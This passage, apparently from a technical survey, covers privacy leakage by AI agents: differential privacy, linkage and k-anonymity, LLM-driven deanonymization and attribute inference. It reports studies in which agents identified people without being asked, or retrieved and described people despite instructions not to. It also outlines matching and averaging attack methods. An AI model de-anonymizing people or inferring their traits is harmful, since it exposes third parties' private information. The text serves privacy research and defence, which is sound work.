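Dwork and Nissim, with Frank McSherry and Adam Smith, published a definition in 2006 that covers both certain and probable inferences. A program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

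P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The number ε is the privacy loss. One person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and at most 2.72 at ε = 1.

Suppose a user knows the union status of everyone except Ben and thinks he is equally likely to be a member or not. One count with ε = 1 can move the odds from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, so the user's chance of guessing right rises from 50% to at most 73%, a leak of at most 0.55 bits. The limit on the change in the odds holds whatever the user already knows, so the operator doesn't have to list each user's background knowledge.

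The usual way to achieve this for a number is the Laplace mechanism. The operator first works out the sensitivity Δ, the most that one person's record could change the result. For a count, Δ is 1. The software then adds random noise z, drawn from a distribution with density

(1/2b) · e^(−|z|/b), where b = Δ/ε

Smaller errors are more likely, and positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely. If one person's record shifts the true result by Δ, the probability density of any output changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which is e^ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 · b, or about 1.41 for a count with ε = 1.

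Pay totals need much more noise. The operator must set a cap on salaries in advance, because a cap taken from the data would reveal the top salary. With a cap of £200,000 and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about £283,000. A user who subtracts one of the legal team's two totals from the other gets the director's £98,000 plus or minus about £400,000. This hides the director's salary, but the noise also makes the team's total of £1,012,000 too inaccurate to be useful. In a company of 10,000 people with a payroll of £500 million, the same noise is an error of about 0.06%.

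### Repeated answers and linked prompts

If a user gets k answers, each with a privacy loss of ε, the total privacy loss is at most kε. An operator can therefore set one limit for a whole series of releases, but careless systems fail to track the total.

The count has sensitivity 1 and a loss of 1 per answer. If the software draws fresh noise every time, a user can request the count 100 times and average the answers. The standard deviation falls from 1.41 to 1.41/√100 = 0.14, so rounding the average gives the exact count more than 99.9% of the time. The total loss is 100, and since e¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, the guarantee no longer provides meaningful protection.

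An operator could instead hold the total loss to 1 by allowing 0.01 per answer. The noise in each answer then has a standard deviation of 141, and averaging all 100 answers only reduces it to 14. It is better to answer once with a loss of 1, save the result and give it again whenever somebody repeats the question. As with overlap checks, the software has to recognise a repeat from the selected records and the calculation, not from the wording.

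Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, measured the same effect in prompts. A bakery that asks a cloud model for pricing advice may want to hide its costs and profit margins from the model's provider. Several tools disguise the numbers before the prompt is sent, typically with a new secret each time. But the provider can see everything sent from the bakery's account, and the bakery keeps asking about the same numbers.

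One disguise multiplies each figure by a secret number between 0.1 and 10. If the first prompt shows a cost of £20, the true cost is between £2 and £200. If the next shows the same cost as £3, it must be between £0.30 and £30, and the two prompts together leave only £2 to £30. For secret multipliers between a and b, drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale, the expected width of the remaining range after n prompts is

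2 log(b/a) / (n + 1)

on that scale. After one prompt, the highest possible value is 100 times the lowest. After 16, it is typically about 1.7 times. A filter that searched the 16 prompts for the real cost would be very unlikely to find it.

Another disguise replaces the numbers with random ones in the same order. In a test on 60 synthetic firms, an attacker who knew the method and typical figures for each sector estimated 25.0% of margins to within five percentage points from one prompt, and 59.4% after 16 linked prompts. Knowing the sector alone gave 20%. A second attacker, designed to exploit both new and reused secrets, gained 30.0 points over the 16 prompts when the secret changed and 0.6 points when it stayed the same. Changing the secret helps the attacker because each new one gives the provider another independent measurement.

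Reusing a disguise doesn't help if the first prompt already reveals the information. For example, if the software multiplies price and cost by the same secret number, the margin, (price − cost)/price, doesn't change, so the provider can calculate it from that prompt.

The study also tested Preempt, a tool that adds noise based on a variant of differential privacy. At its weakest tested setting, recovery of margins rose from 18.9% to 51.1% over 16 prompts. Li and colleagues also found a flaw in the released code, which chooses the range of the noise based on the private value. A value of 99 can come out as 2 but a value of 100 cannot, so anyone who sees a 2 can rule out 100. Differential privacy does not allow such certainty, so the released tool lacks the guarantee across boundaries like the one between 99 and 100.

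The firms were synthetic because real firms don't publish their margins, and the exact percentages may not carry over to real firms. The accumulation still seems robust, since most of the gains survived when the researchers let prices and costs drift by up to 5% between prompts.

### What the guarantee permits

Suppose a smoker takes part in a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then raises the smoker's premium. The study has hurt the smoker, and the insurer now knows more about the smoker's health, but it would have learned the same thing if the smoker had never taken part. Differential privacy permits this inference because it limits only what can be learned from including any one person's record.

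Abowd and colleagues give an example from the census. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White in 2020, so a reader can guess that a particular resident is White and usually be right. The guess would be just as accurate if that resident had not responded to the census.

Dalenius's definition counts both inferences as disclosures. As a target, it would require that nobody can learn anything about a person from the statistics that they could not have learned without them. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful release can meet this target. Suppose a colleague has heard that Grace earns £3,000 less than the average solicitor in the country. The colleague learns little from this until somebody publishes the national average, but can then calculate Grace's salary exactly, even if her pay was not included in the average.

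Their general proof constructs such background knowledge for any release from which readers learn something new. The background knowledge is a secret about a person, scrambled with a key that a reader can work out only from the statistics. The scrambled secret is useless on its own, but a reader who also has the release can unscramble it. An operator could prevent this only by publishing nothing new to readers.

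This means no one can promise that an agent's answers will never help anybody guess a protected fact. A user may know something like the hint about Grace, and an agent with web search may find it. With differential privacy, an operator can keep a weaker promise, which concerns only one person's record.

### Where the guarantee works for agents

Adding noise to published statistics carries over best to AI agents when they report totals over many people. The database should add the noise before the language model sees the result. If the model sees only the noisy figure, no later reasoning or conversation can increase the privacy loss. The operator still has to divide a limited total privacy loss among the queries. With a total loss of 1 spread over 50 queries, each count has noise with a standard deviation of about 71. That hardly matters for ten million customers, but it is larger than any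 count from a department of 40.

Some retrieval systems, which look up documents and let a model answer from them, can also use differential privacy. A system can split the retrieved documents into many groups, have the model propose the next word from each group, and choose among the proposals by a vote with noise added to the counts. A symptom that appears in fifty patients' notes can win the vote, but one patient's phone number almost certainly can't. Lahjouji and Colaco also describe systems that generate an artificial set of documents under differential privacy, which an agent can then search freely with no further privacy loss. They consider tracking the total privacy loss across a session of many steps an open problem, which raises the question of a leakage budget for a whole task.

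The differential privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If the privacy loss is bounded at 1 per document and a planned merger appears in 200 emails, the bound for the merger is 200. Differential privacy protects what is specific to one record, but a company secret that many people have discussed looks like a general fact about the company.

Differential privacy works poorly when the question is about one person. Suppose the personnel agent protects its three answers about the employee under investigation with a privacy loss of 1 each, by giving the true answer 73% of the time and the false one otherwise. The curious colleague then identifies Chloe with probability 0.73³ = 0.39 instead of 1, so the leak falls from 3 bits to about 1.6. But a manager who needs the answers for planning gets a wrong one more than a quarter of the time. To make the colleague's gain negligible,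 the agent would have to answer almost at random.

Many tasks allow no error. A personal assistant must give its owner the real time of a clinic appointment, and a payroll agent must pay the director the correct salary. Each of these facts is harmless for one recipient to know but protected from another. Adding noise can't protect the fact from only one of them, because it makes the answer less accurate for both.

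## Matching anonymous text to a named person

Adding noise works for totals, but agents also pass on records and documents about one person, such as a case history for a specialist or a complaint for a manager. The usual protection is to remove the name and leave everything else accurate. A recipient may still find the same details next to a name elsewhere, and matching the two is called linkage.

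### Postcode, birth date and sex

In the 1990s most US states collected records of hospital stays, and many shared copies with researchers or sold them to companies. The records had no names, addresses or phone numbers, but they often included the patient's ZIP code, date of birth and sex. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave the same three details next to each voter's name and address, so anyone with both files could match names to diagnoses. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's project, the earliest example of such a match was the medical record of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

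Sex, ZIP code and date of birth can together identify a person because there are far more combinations of the three than there are people. Cambridge had 54,805 registered voters. With two sexes, five ZIP codes and 100 years of birthdays, there were 2 × 5 × 365 × 100 = 365,000 possible combinations. Even in a ZIP code with 100 women born in the same year, each has a (364/365)⁹⁹ = 76% chance of a birthday that none of the others shares.

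*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated from the 1990 census that the combination of ZIP code, date of birth and sex was unique for 87% of Americans. The figure was 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and 18% with county. A later paper, Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used the 2000 census and put the ZIP code figure at 63%.

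An attacker also needs a list that includes the target. Sweeney's team later tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had published their DNA and health profiles. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that about 579 profiles included all three details and the team named 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames as correct.

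Birth date, ZIP code and sex are quasi-identifiers, meaning that each fits many people but the combination often fits only one. A pattern filter could at least mask these three, because each has a fixed format or a short list of values.

### Matching film ratings

In 2006, the film-rental company Netflix published a dataset for a machine-learning competition that had no such details to mask. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that the dataset contained about 100 million ratings by nearly 500,000 subscribers. Netflix had replaced the usernames with random numbers, leaving the films each subscriber had rated, the number of stars they gave each one, and the date of each rating.

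Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, matched some anonymous Netflix records to users of the Internet Movie Database, where people rate films publicly. The Netflix records then revealed those users' apparent political preferences. The method gives more weight to rare films, because two accounts that rated the same obscure documentary are more likely to belong to one person than two that rated the same blockbuster. It tolerates small differences in ratings and dates, and it accepts the best match only if that match is well ahead of the second best.

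Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested how few ratings it takes to pick out a Netflix user. They drew 1,000 users at random and gave the 2008 method a few ratings from one of them, with about half the ratings off by a star and the dates off by up to three weeks. With eight ratings, the method found the right user about 98% of the time. With two, it succeeded 56% or 60% of the time, depending on how much error in the dates it allowed. Given two ratings and only a plain-English description of the task, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and one using Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time. So an agent does not always beat the 2008 method, but using one doesn't require writing a matching program.

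### k-anonymity

Sweeney helped to develop a remedy called k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 other records. The publisher achieves this by making the details less precise. Here a clinic does it for six patients:

| True age | True postcode | Published age | Published postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | LS6 1AB | 30–39 | LS6 | Asthma |
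| 34 | LS6 2QT | 30–39 | LS6 | Depression |
| 38 | LS6 4HN | 30–39 | LS6 | Epilepsy |
| 42 | LS8 1DP | 40–49 | LS8 | Diabetes |
| 45 | LS8 3RE | 40–49 | LS8 | Diabetes |
| 47 | LS8 5JW | 40–49 | LS8 | Diabetes |

Anyone who knows a 34-year-old patient at LS6 2QT can find the patient's row in the table with the true values and read the diagnosis. In the published version, three rows fit that patient, so a guess has a one in three chance of being right. The published table is 3-anonymous because every row matches two others.

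The second group still reveals the diagnosis of anyone known to be in it, because all three of its patients have diabetes. Refinements such as l-diversity address this by also requiring each group to have more than one value in the sensitive column.

The protection also depends on the publisher choosing the right columns. If the clinic added admission dates and a neighbour remembered the day the ambulance came, only one row might fit again. In Netflix's data, any of the 17,770 films could help with a match. Making each subscriber's ratings identical to two other people's would probably have removed most of the information the competitors needed.

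### Linking online accounts

Netflix's data was at least a table. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that matches people from their ordinary posts and comments. It has four stages:

1. A language model reads a person's posts and extracts details such as profession, city and interests.
2. A search program compares this summary with those of all the candidates and makes a shortlist of the most similar.
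3. A language model examines the shortlist and picks the likeliest match, or none.
4. The system ranks its matches by confidence, so that the attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

The researchers tested the system on cases where they already knew the correct match. For one test, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts but kept employers, cities and interests. The system had to find each person's account among about 89,000. For the other tests, they split individual Reddit users' histories in two and asked the system to match the halves.

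Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of all the people that it matches correctly. The table gives recall with the confidence threshold set for 99% precision:

| Test | Candidates | Netflix-style method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Film comments in different Reddit forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
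| Reddit comments before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | near 0% | about a third |

At 90% precision, recall was 54.2% in the LinkedIn test and 8.5% in the film test. Recall in the film test rose with how much people had written, from 3.1% for users who had discussed only one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had discussed ten or more.

The older method did badly in the LinkedIn test partly because it was limited to a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as programming languages and employers, while the language models could use anything in the posts. Comparing the candidates in detail also mattered. The search stage alone had a recall of 4.4% at 99% precision.

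These recall figures probably overstate the danger to people who try to stay anonymous, since someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide. Everyone in these tests also had a match among the candidates, which a real attacker could not assume. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 anonymous accounts have a match, and an attacker correctly names half of those and wrongly names 1% of the rest. That gives 50 right answers and 99 wrong ones, a precision of 34%. The attacker can raise precision by keeping only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system, without its final ranking stage, could still find about 9% of matchable people at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match.

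The researchers also tested an agent that searched the web on its own, which cost $1 to $4 per person. It named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, with 90% precision. It also named 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Nobody outside Anthropic has the true names for those interviews, so the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

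### Tests with known identities

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 model configurations on 822 artificial interviews about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. A language model wrote each interview from the facts on those pages, and reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. The five best configurations named 47% to 48% of the people. For six configurations, 89% to 97% of the answers the model marked as high-confidence were correct. All these people had put a lot about themselves online, so the rates would be lower for the general public.

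Sweeney had to buy the list with the names, while an agent can search for it. Once the right person appeared in a search result, the agents identified them in 91% of cases. Blocking web search does not solve the problem, because three open-weight models, which anyone can download, named 15% to 28% of the people from their training alone.

An agent may also make a match that nobody requested. Ko and his co-authors gave models two small tables, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person in both. The user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 46 of 60 cases (77%) and GPT-5 in 8 (13%). Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced the rate to 7% for Claude 4.5 and zero for GPT-5, but task completion fell from 97% to 92% for Claude 4.5 and from 87% to 77% for GPT-5. The tables had only ten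 rows each, which makes a match easier to notice. The same match is possible when two agents each hold one table and a recipient can query both.

### Removing more than names

Wen and Li tested a pattern filter, Microsoft's Presidio, on 143 of the same interview transcripts, all from people whom at least one model had already identified. Average accuracy across 12 configurations fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model could still name the person in 85.3% of the transcripts. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. A job description, a project and a span of years can identify somebody even when Presidio finds little or nothing to mask.

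Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered accuracy to 34.2%. Some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the right person. False details also make the document less useful to honest readers and may lead an attacker to the wrong person.

Telling the model not to identify anyone reduced accuracy to 21.6%, the lowest of all. But in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the agent had already retrieved it, and 58% still described the person in some detail. One response replaced the name with a privacy notice, then gave the person's field, position and two institutions. A filter that looks for names would pass that response, but a recipient could probably find the person by searching for the description.

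Language models can also rewrite the text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, use one model to guess personal details from a text and then rewrite the passages that revealed them. Guessing a trait such as the writer's city can do harm even without a name, and removing the clues to it also leaves less to match to a person. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, add a web search to look for further identifying details in each document. Their system, AURA, replaces those details with vaguer ones and checks several versions for privacy and usefulness.

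They tested these methods on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an agent had already linked to a specific person or a small group. The ranges cover three attacking models and, for AURA, several versions of the system:

| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Rewriting by Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with eight fixed categories | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
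| AURA with categories added for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The eight fixed categories were age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. When AURA used GPT-4.1 for rewriting, the three attackers identified 8, 14 and 10 interviews with the fixed list, and 4, 6 and 0 with the added categories. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that many of the remaining clues were outside any standard list. Only the method in the last row of the table has a mathematical guarantee, and the text it produced was useless.

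### k-anonymity for prose

An operator can still use k-anonymity when an agent exports a table with fixed columns. The export tool can group ages and postcodes and refuse any row that fewer than k people share, provided the operator has chosen the right columns. But the agent might instead summarise a complaint from "a night-shift nurse who has just come back from a year in Norway". Shift patterns and years abroad are unlikely to be on anyone's list of quasi-identifiers, but the nurse's colleagues will know who complained. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, explain that there is no limit to the types of quasi-identifier that text can contain.

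Text also lacks a defined population. The clinic can count how many of its patients share an age band and a postcode, but no one has a table of all the people who might fit a paragraph. Researchers have tried to adapt k-anonymity to text since at least 2008. Morris, Chiu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Text Deidentification*, used a database of named profiles as the population. Their program removes words until a matching model can no longer narrow the text to fewer than k profiles, and it kept more than half the words. This protects against that model with that database, but an agent on the open web may have a better model and will have more data.

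Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, had language models estimate the number of people who fit a text. For example, if 2% of a town's 60,000 residents are nurses and 10% of those nurses are men, a complaint from a male nurse there has

k = 60,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 120

The 10% has to be the share of men among nurses. Using the share of men in the whole town, about 50%, would give 600. The method works out which details depend on each other, estimates each percentage and multiplies them. On Reddit posts and chatbot conversations, its answer was within a factor of five of a careful human estimate 73% of the time. An estimate of 20 could mean anything from 4 to 100, and over a quarter were further off than that. A correct k of 1 means only that somebody who already knows all these details could find the writer, not that any stranger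 could.

Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, tried using such estimates as a tuning target in a system where a small local model rewrites a user's question before sending it to a commercial chatbot. They tuned the rewriting instructions for answer quality and a high estimated k. Across six local models, the k score changed by less than five points out of 100. Leakage of direct identifiers, which they had left out of the target, rose for four of the six. When the estimator cannot work out the population, it assumes 400 million people, so a detail too unusual to appear in any statistics may count as safe.

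The more practical test is to have an agent try to identify people from the document before release, as AURA does when it searches for identifying details. If the agent fails to name anyone, the operator knows only that one model failed using what was online that day. A recipient who keeps the document can try again with a better model, or after new information appears online, such as photographs the nurse posts from Norway.

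## Guessing personal traits from ordinary text and memory

A recipient who already has a person's name can still learn something private about them. In an example from *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The travel coordinator who reads the request can probably guess the condition, but a filter that searches the message for "diabetes" would find nothing. Deducing an unstated characteristic of a person from other information about them is called attribute inference.

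### Traits in Reddit comments

Language models made such guesses easy. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They spent about 112 hours going through the profiles by hand and recording up to eight traits for each: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Nine language models then tried to guess the same traits from the comments alone. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for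 income. The researchers estimated that the models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time. They did not ask the Reddit users to confirm the labels, so these figures show how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human investigator, who could also be wrong.

Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through Azure Language Service, a commercial Microsoft tool. It replaced every place, organisation, date, age and number it detected with asterisks, along with words such as "husband". GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, although the tool was supposed to remove every location. The tool worked best on comments that more or less stated the answer, where accuracy across the traits tested fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. On comments where the human labellers had to reason to the answer, accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%.

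*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) had better labels because its 208 Reddit users had stated their age and sex in profile tags. The researchers filtered out comments that gave the answer directly. For the 143 users whose histories every tested method could process, GPT-4o still got 94.8% of the ages and sexes right, counting an age range as right if it included the true age. The researchers also built a system that traces each guess to particular posts, typically about 3% of a user's total. Given only those posts, a model guessed the trait correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. A user could therefore hide a lot by editing a few posts, but would have trouble telling which posts to edit.

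### How an agent's memory draws out more

Staab's team also built a chatbot that steered conversations towards its user's age, sex and location. It guessed 59.2% of these traits correctly, even though the simulated users were told not to reveal them. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, tested whether an ordinary helpful agent also draws out personal information without trying to.

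The researchers simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes copied from one respondent to a US Census Bureau survey. The attributes included age, income, citizenship, disability and health insurance. A language model played each user and made 80 everyday requests to an agent, one per session. After each session, the agent wrote a summary of what the user had said and added it to a permanent record. The agent kept this record in every run, but could read it during later sessions in only half of them.

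The researchers measured leakage by giving a model the whole record and asking it to guess all 24 attributes. Leakage is the share it guessed correctly, with less weight on attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. The model plays the role of someone who obtains the record through a breach or through the agent's dealings with other services.

After 80 sessions, leakage was 5 to 8 percentage points higher with memory than without it for all four agents tested. The gap generally grew over time. Early on, memory sometimes reduced leakage because users wrote less when they did not have to repeat themselves.

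The extra leakage came from a loop. In one simulation, a user mentions changing shifts and the agent records it. In a later session, the agent's advice assumes that the user works shifts. The user accepts this and adds a new detail, which the agent also records. When the agent had memory, 38.1% of its replies mentioned something about the user that came only from an earlier session. Users stated attributes in their opening messages about equally often whether the agent had memory (21.2% of messages) or not (20.5%). After the agent had replied, the rates were 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without.

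To test whether the loop reinforces itself, the researchers had another model edit the agent's replies for ten sessions, removing every mention of some randomly chosen attributes. Users went on to state 37 in every 1,000 of these attributes for the first time, compared with 58 in every 1,000 of the attributes left alone. If each mention had influenced only the user's next message, the reduction would have been about 9 per 1,000 instead of 21, so the mentions must also have led to further mentions.

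Users reveal the truth when they correct a wrong assumption, and declining to discuss a subject is also a clue. Among users instructed not to state their attributes, those without health insurance refused to discuss it 21% of the time, compared with 7% for those with insurance. After a refusal, the model guessed "uninsured" more often, so its accuracy rose from 27% to 41% for people without insurance and fell from 90% to 71% for people with it.

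Kaneko and colleagues tried several remedies. Two were filters on the user's messages, in which language models acted as judges. The direct filter rejected any message that stated or confirmed an attribute, and the user had to write it again. The strict filter also rejected messages containing clues, and its judge could see the user's true attributes. Both are much stronger than a pattern filter. The table gives averages for two of the agents after 80 sessions, with quality scored out of five:

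| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence with earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, direct filter | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Memory, strict filter | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Memory, user's messages anonymised | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory, stored summaries anonymised | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Memory, agent told not to mention attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

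The instruction in the last row tells the agent not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm a personal attribute unless the user raises it. This removed the extra leakage caused by memory and kept most of the benefit, but it did not reduce the other 53%.

Simulated users may not behave like real ones, so the team also ran a pilot with eight people, who talked to an agent about their own affairs for 30 sessions. The agent's memory was on for half the sessions. The team told participants not to state any of eight attributes, but by the end the agent had correctly inferred three to six for each person. For all eight people, more of the attributes first came out while memory was on, though the sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect. For seven of them, the agent correctly inferred at least one attribute that they did not remember stating.

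### When everyone in a group has the same diagnosis

Tables can also reveal personal traits without identifying anyone. In the clinic's k-anonymous table, all three patients in the LS8 group had diabetes, so hiding which record belonged to which patient did not conceal their diagnoses.

The simplest form of l-diversity, which Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed in 2006, requires at least l different values in each group's sensitive column. The LS8 group contains one, so the clinic might merge all six patients into a single group aged 30 to 49 in LS6 or LS8. This group has four diagnoses, but half of its patients have diabetes, so a reader who guesses diabetes is right half the time and not one time in four. A stricter version of the rule takes the proportions into account by requiring the entropy of the diagnoses to be at least log₂ l. For the merged group the entropy is

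½ × log₂ 2 + 3 × ⅙ × log₂ 6 = 1.79 bits

and 2^1.79 is about 3.5, so the group passes for l = 3 but not for l = 4.

A diverse group can still reveal a lot. Suppose one patient in a hundred across a large table has HIV, but half of the patients in one group do. The group is 2-diverse, yet a reader who places a neighbour in it goes from a 1% suspicion to a 50% one. In 2007 Ninghui Li, Tiancheng Li and Suresh Venkatasubramanian proposed t-closeness, which compares each group with the whole table. If p(x) is the share of the group with diagnosis x and q(x) is the share of the whole table, the distance between them (for categories with no natural order) is

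D = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

and no group may have a distance above t. In the clinic's whole table, half of the patients have diabetes and a sixth have each of the other three conditions. For the original LS8 group,

D = ½ × (|1 − ½| + 3 × |0 − ⅙|) = ½

The merged group is the whole table, so its distance is 0. Readers still learn that half of the clinic's patients have diabetes, which t-closeness allows because it limits only what a reader can learn from a person's group beyond what the whole table shows.

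An operator can build either check into a tool that exports tables, but neither works on free text such as the comment about the hook turn.

### Rewriting until the attacker fails

The closest equivalent for text is the rewriting method of Staab and colleagues. One model guesses the writer's personal traits from the text and explains its guesses, and another rewrites the text to remove the clues. They repeat this until the first model has no guesses left or they reach a fixed number of rounds.

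The researchers tested this on 426 of the Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the final attacker. It correctly guessed 86.7% of the traits from the original comments, 66.3% after Azure's redaction and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. A rewriter without the attacker's explanations protected the text less in five rounds than the full method did in two.

Fifty people rated samples of the results on a separate set of synthetic texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the rewritten texts 0.73 for preserving meaning and Azure's 0.47. Azure's texts probably scored lower because rows of asterisks are hard to read. But the score for rewriting fell with each round, from 0.79 after one to 0.67 after three.

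More recent tests used stronger attackers. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a model small enough to run on the user's own machine, so that nobody has to send private text to an outside company to have it anonymised. They tested it on synthetic comments with GLM-5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as both the attacker and the judge of meaning:

| Version of the text | Traits guessed, main set | Meaning score | Traits guessed, hard set | Meaning score |
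|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Azure redaction | 61.0% | 0.94 | 73.4% | 0.90 |
| Rewriting with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 | 45.4% | 0.68 |
| Small model, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 | 37.9% | 0.48 |
| Small model, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 | 33.2% | 0.36 |

Azure's redaction made almost no difference on the main set. Rewriting helped much more, but the most private version lost more than half the meaning, and the attacker still guessed a fifth to a third of the traits. The small model learned to hide eight traits, and how well it would hide others, such as health or political views, is unknown.

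A rewriter can also learn to beat one attacker without removing the information. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rewarded their model only for causing wrong guesses, it learned to disguise the clues just enough to fool the attacker it trained against. GLM-5 then guessed 43.0% of the traits on the hard set, compared with 37.7% when they penalised every confident guess by the attacker, right or wrong.

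For one trait, income, the treatments hardly changed GLM-5's accuracy. It guessed income correctly 56.1% of the time from the original comments in the main set, and between 46% and 61% of the time after every treatment. The rewriters may have missed the clues to income, or GLM-5 may have mostly named a common income level, which it could do without reading the text. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

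### Is a correct guess a leak?

The same problem affects the 53% leakage from agents without memory. Most Americans have health insurance, have an internet connection and have never served in the armed forces, so a model can get many attributes right by guessing the most common answer. Kaneko and colleagues chose profiles that covered rare values, which makes such guessing less effective, and they recommend interpreting the results by comparing conditions.

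Researchers disagree about whether such guesses violate privacy. In 2021 a group led by Christopher Kenny showed that analysts could still predict voters' race well from their names and addresses after the Census Bureau had added noise to its statistics. Specialists in differential privacy and cryptography replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that treating such predictions as a privacy violation was "a common but serious mistake". The same objection applies to guessing the race of a resident of Lincoln County. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* likewise calls guessing the majority race on each block a "simple inference non-attack", because the Bureau means to publish which group is the majority.

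Machine-learning researchers have had to discount results for the same reason. Some attacks try to recover a missing detail of a person's record from a model trained on that record. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compared several of these attacks with imputation, which fills in the missing detail from known correlations without using the trained model. Three of the attacks did worse than imputation, so their apparent success was not evidence that the model had leaked anything.

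Huang and colleagues, by contrast, count any inference of a sensitive attribute from an assistant's reply as a violation, because the recipient cannot unlearn it. The person with diabetes is no better off if the coordinator used general knowledge to work out the diagnosis.

Both positions are reasonable, but whether the reader used a population pattern is a poor way to separate them, because nearly every inference uses one. The coordinator's inference relied on the fact that people with diabetes often need to keep medicine cold, and GPT-4's relied on where drivers make hook turns. A better test is where the reader got the detail to which the pattern applies. The coordinator got it from the assistant's message, while a reader who guesses that a stranger has health insurance because most people do needs no message.

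In a harder case, Staab and colleagues' system removed every reference to a writer's sex, but the attacker still guessed correctly that the writer was a woman because the comment was about shades of lipstick. The researchers were unsure whether to call this text anonymised. The guess relies on a stereotype, but the comment still leaked information, because without it the attacker would have had no reason to apply the stereotype. The writer may not mind the leak, and removing it would mean removing the subject of the comment.

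*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) compares three ways to measure disclosure, which give different answers for the hotel booking:

- An absolute measure asks how confident the coordinator is after reading the message. It would blame the assistant even if the coordinator already knew the diagnosis.
- A before-and-after measure asks how much the message increased that confidence. The leakage in bits used for the eight employees is of this kind. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that it counts even general knowledge, like the finding in the smoking study, as a violation.
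- A counterfactual measure asks how much more the coordinator can infer than if the assistant had written the message without access to the diagnosis. Differential privacy uses a comparison of this kind for one person's record.

In the 2023 comparison, no measure met every reasonable requirement, but the counterfactual measure met the most and the absolute measure the fewest. The counterfactual measure also suits agents because the operator can run the counterfactual by deleting the fact from the agent's memory and asking it to do the task again.

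### Measuring what the agent added

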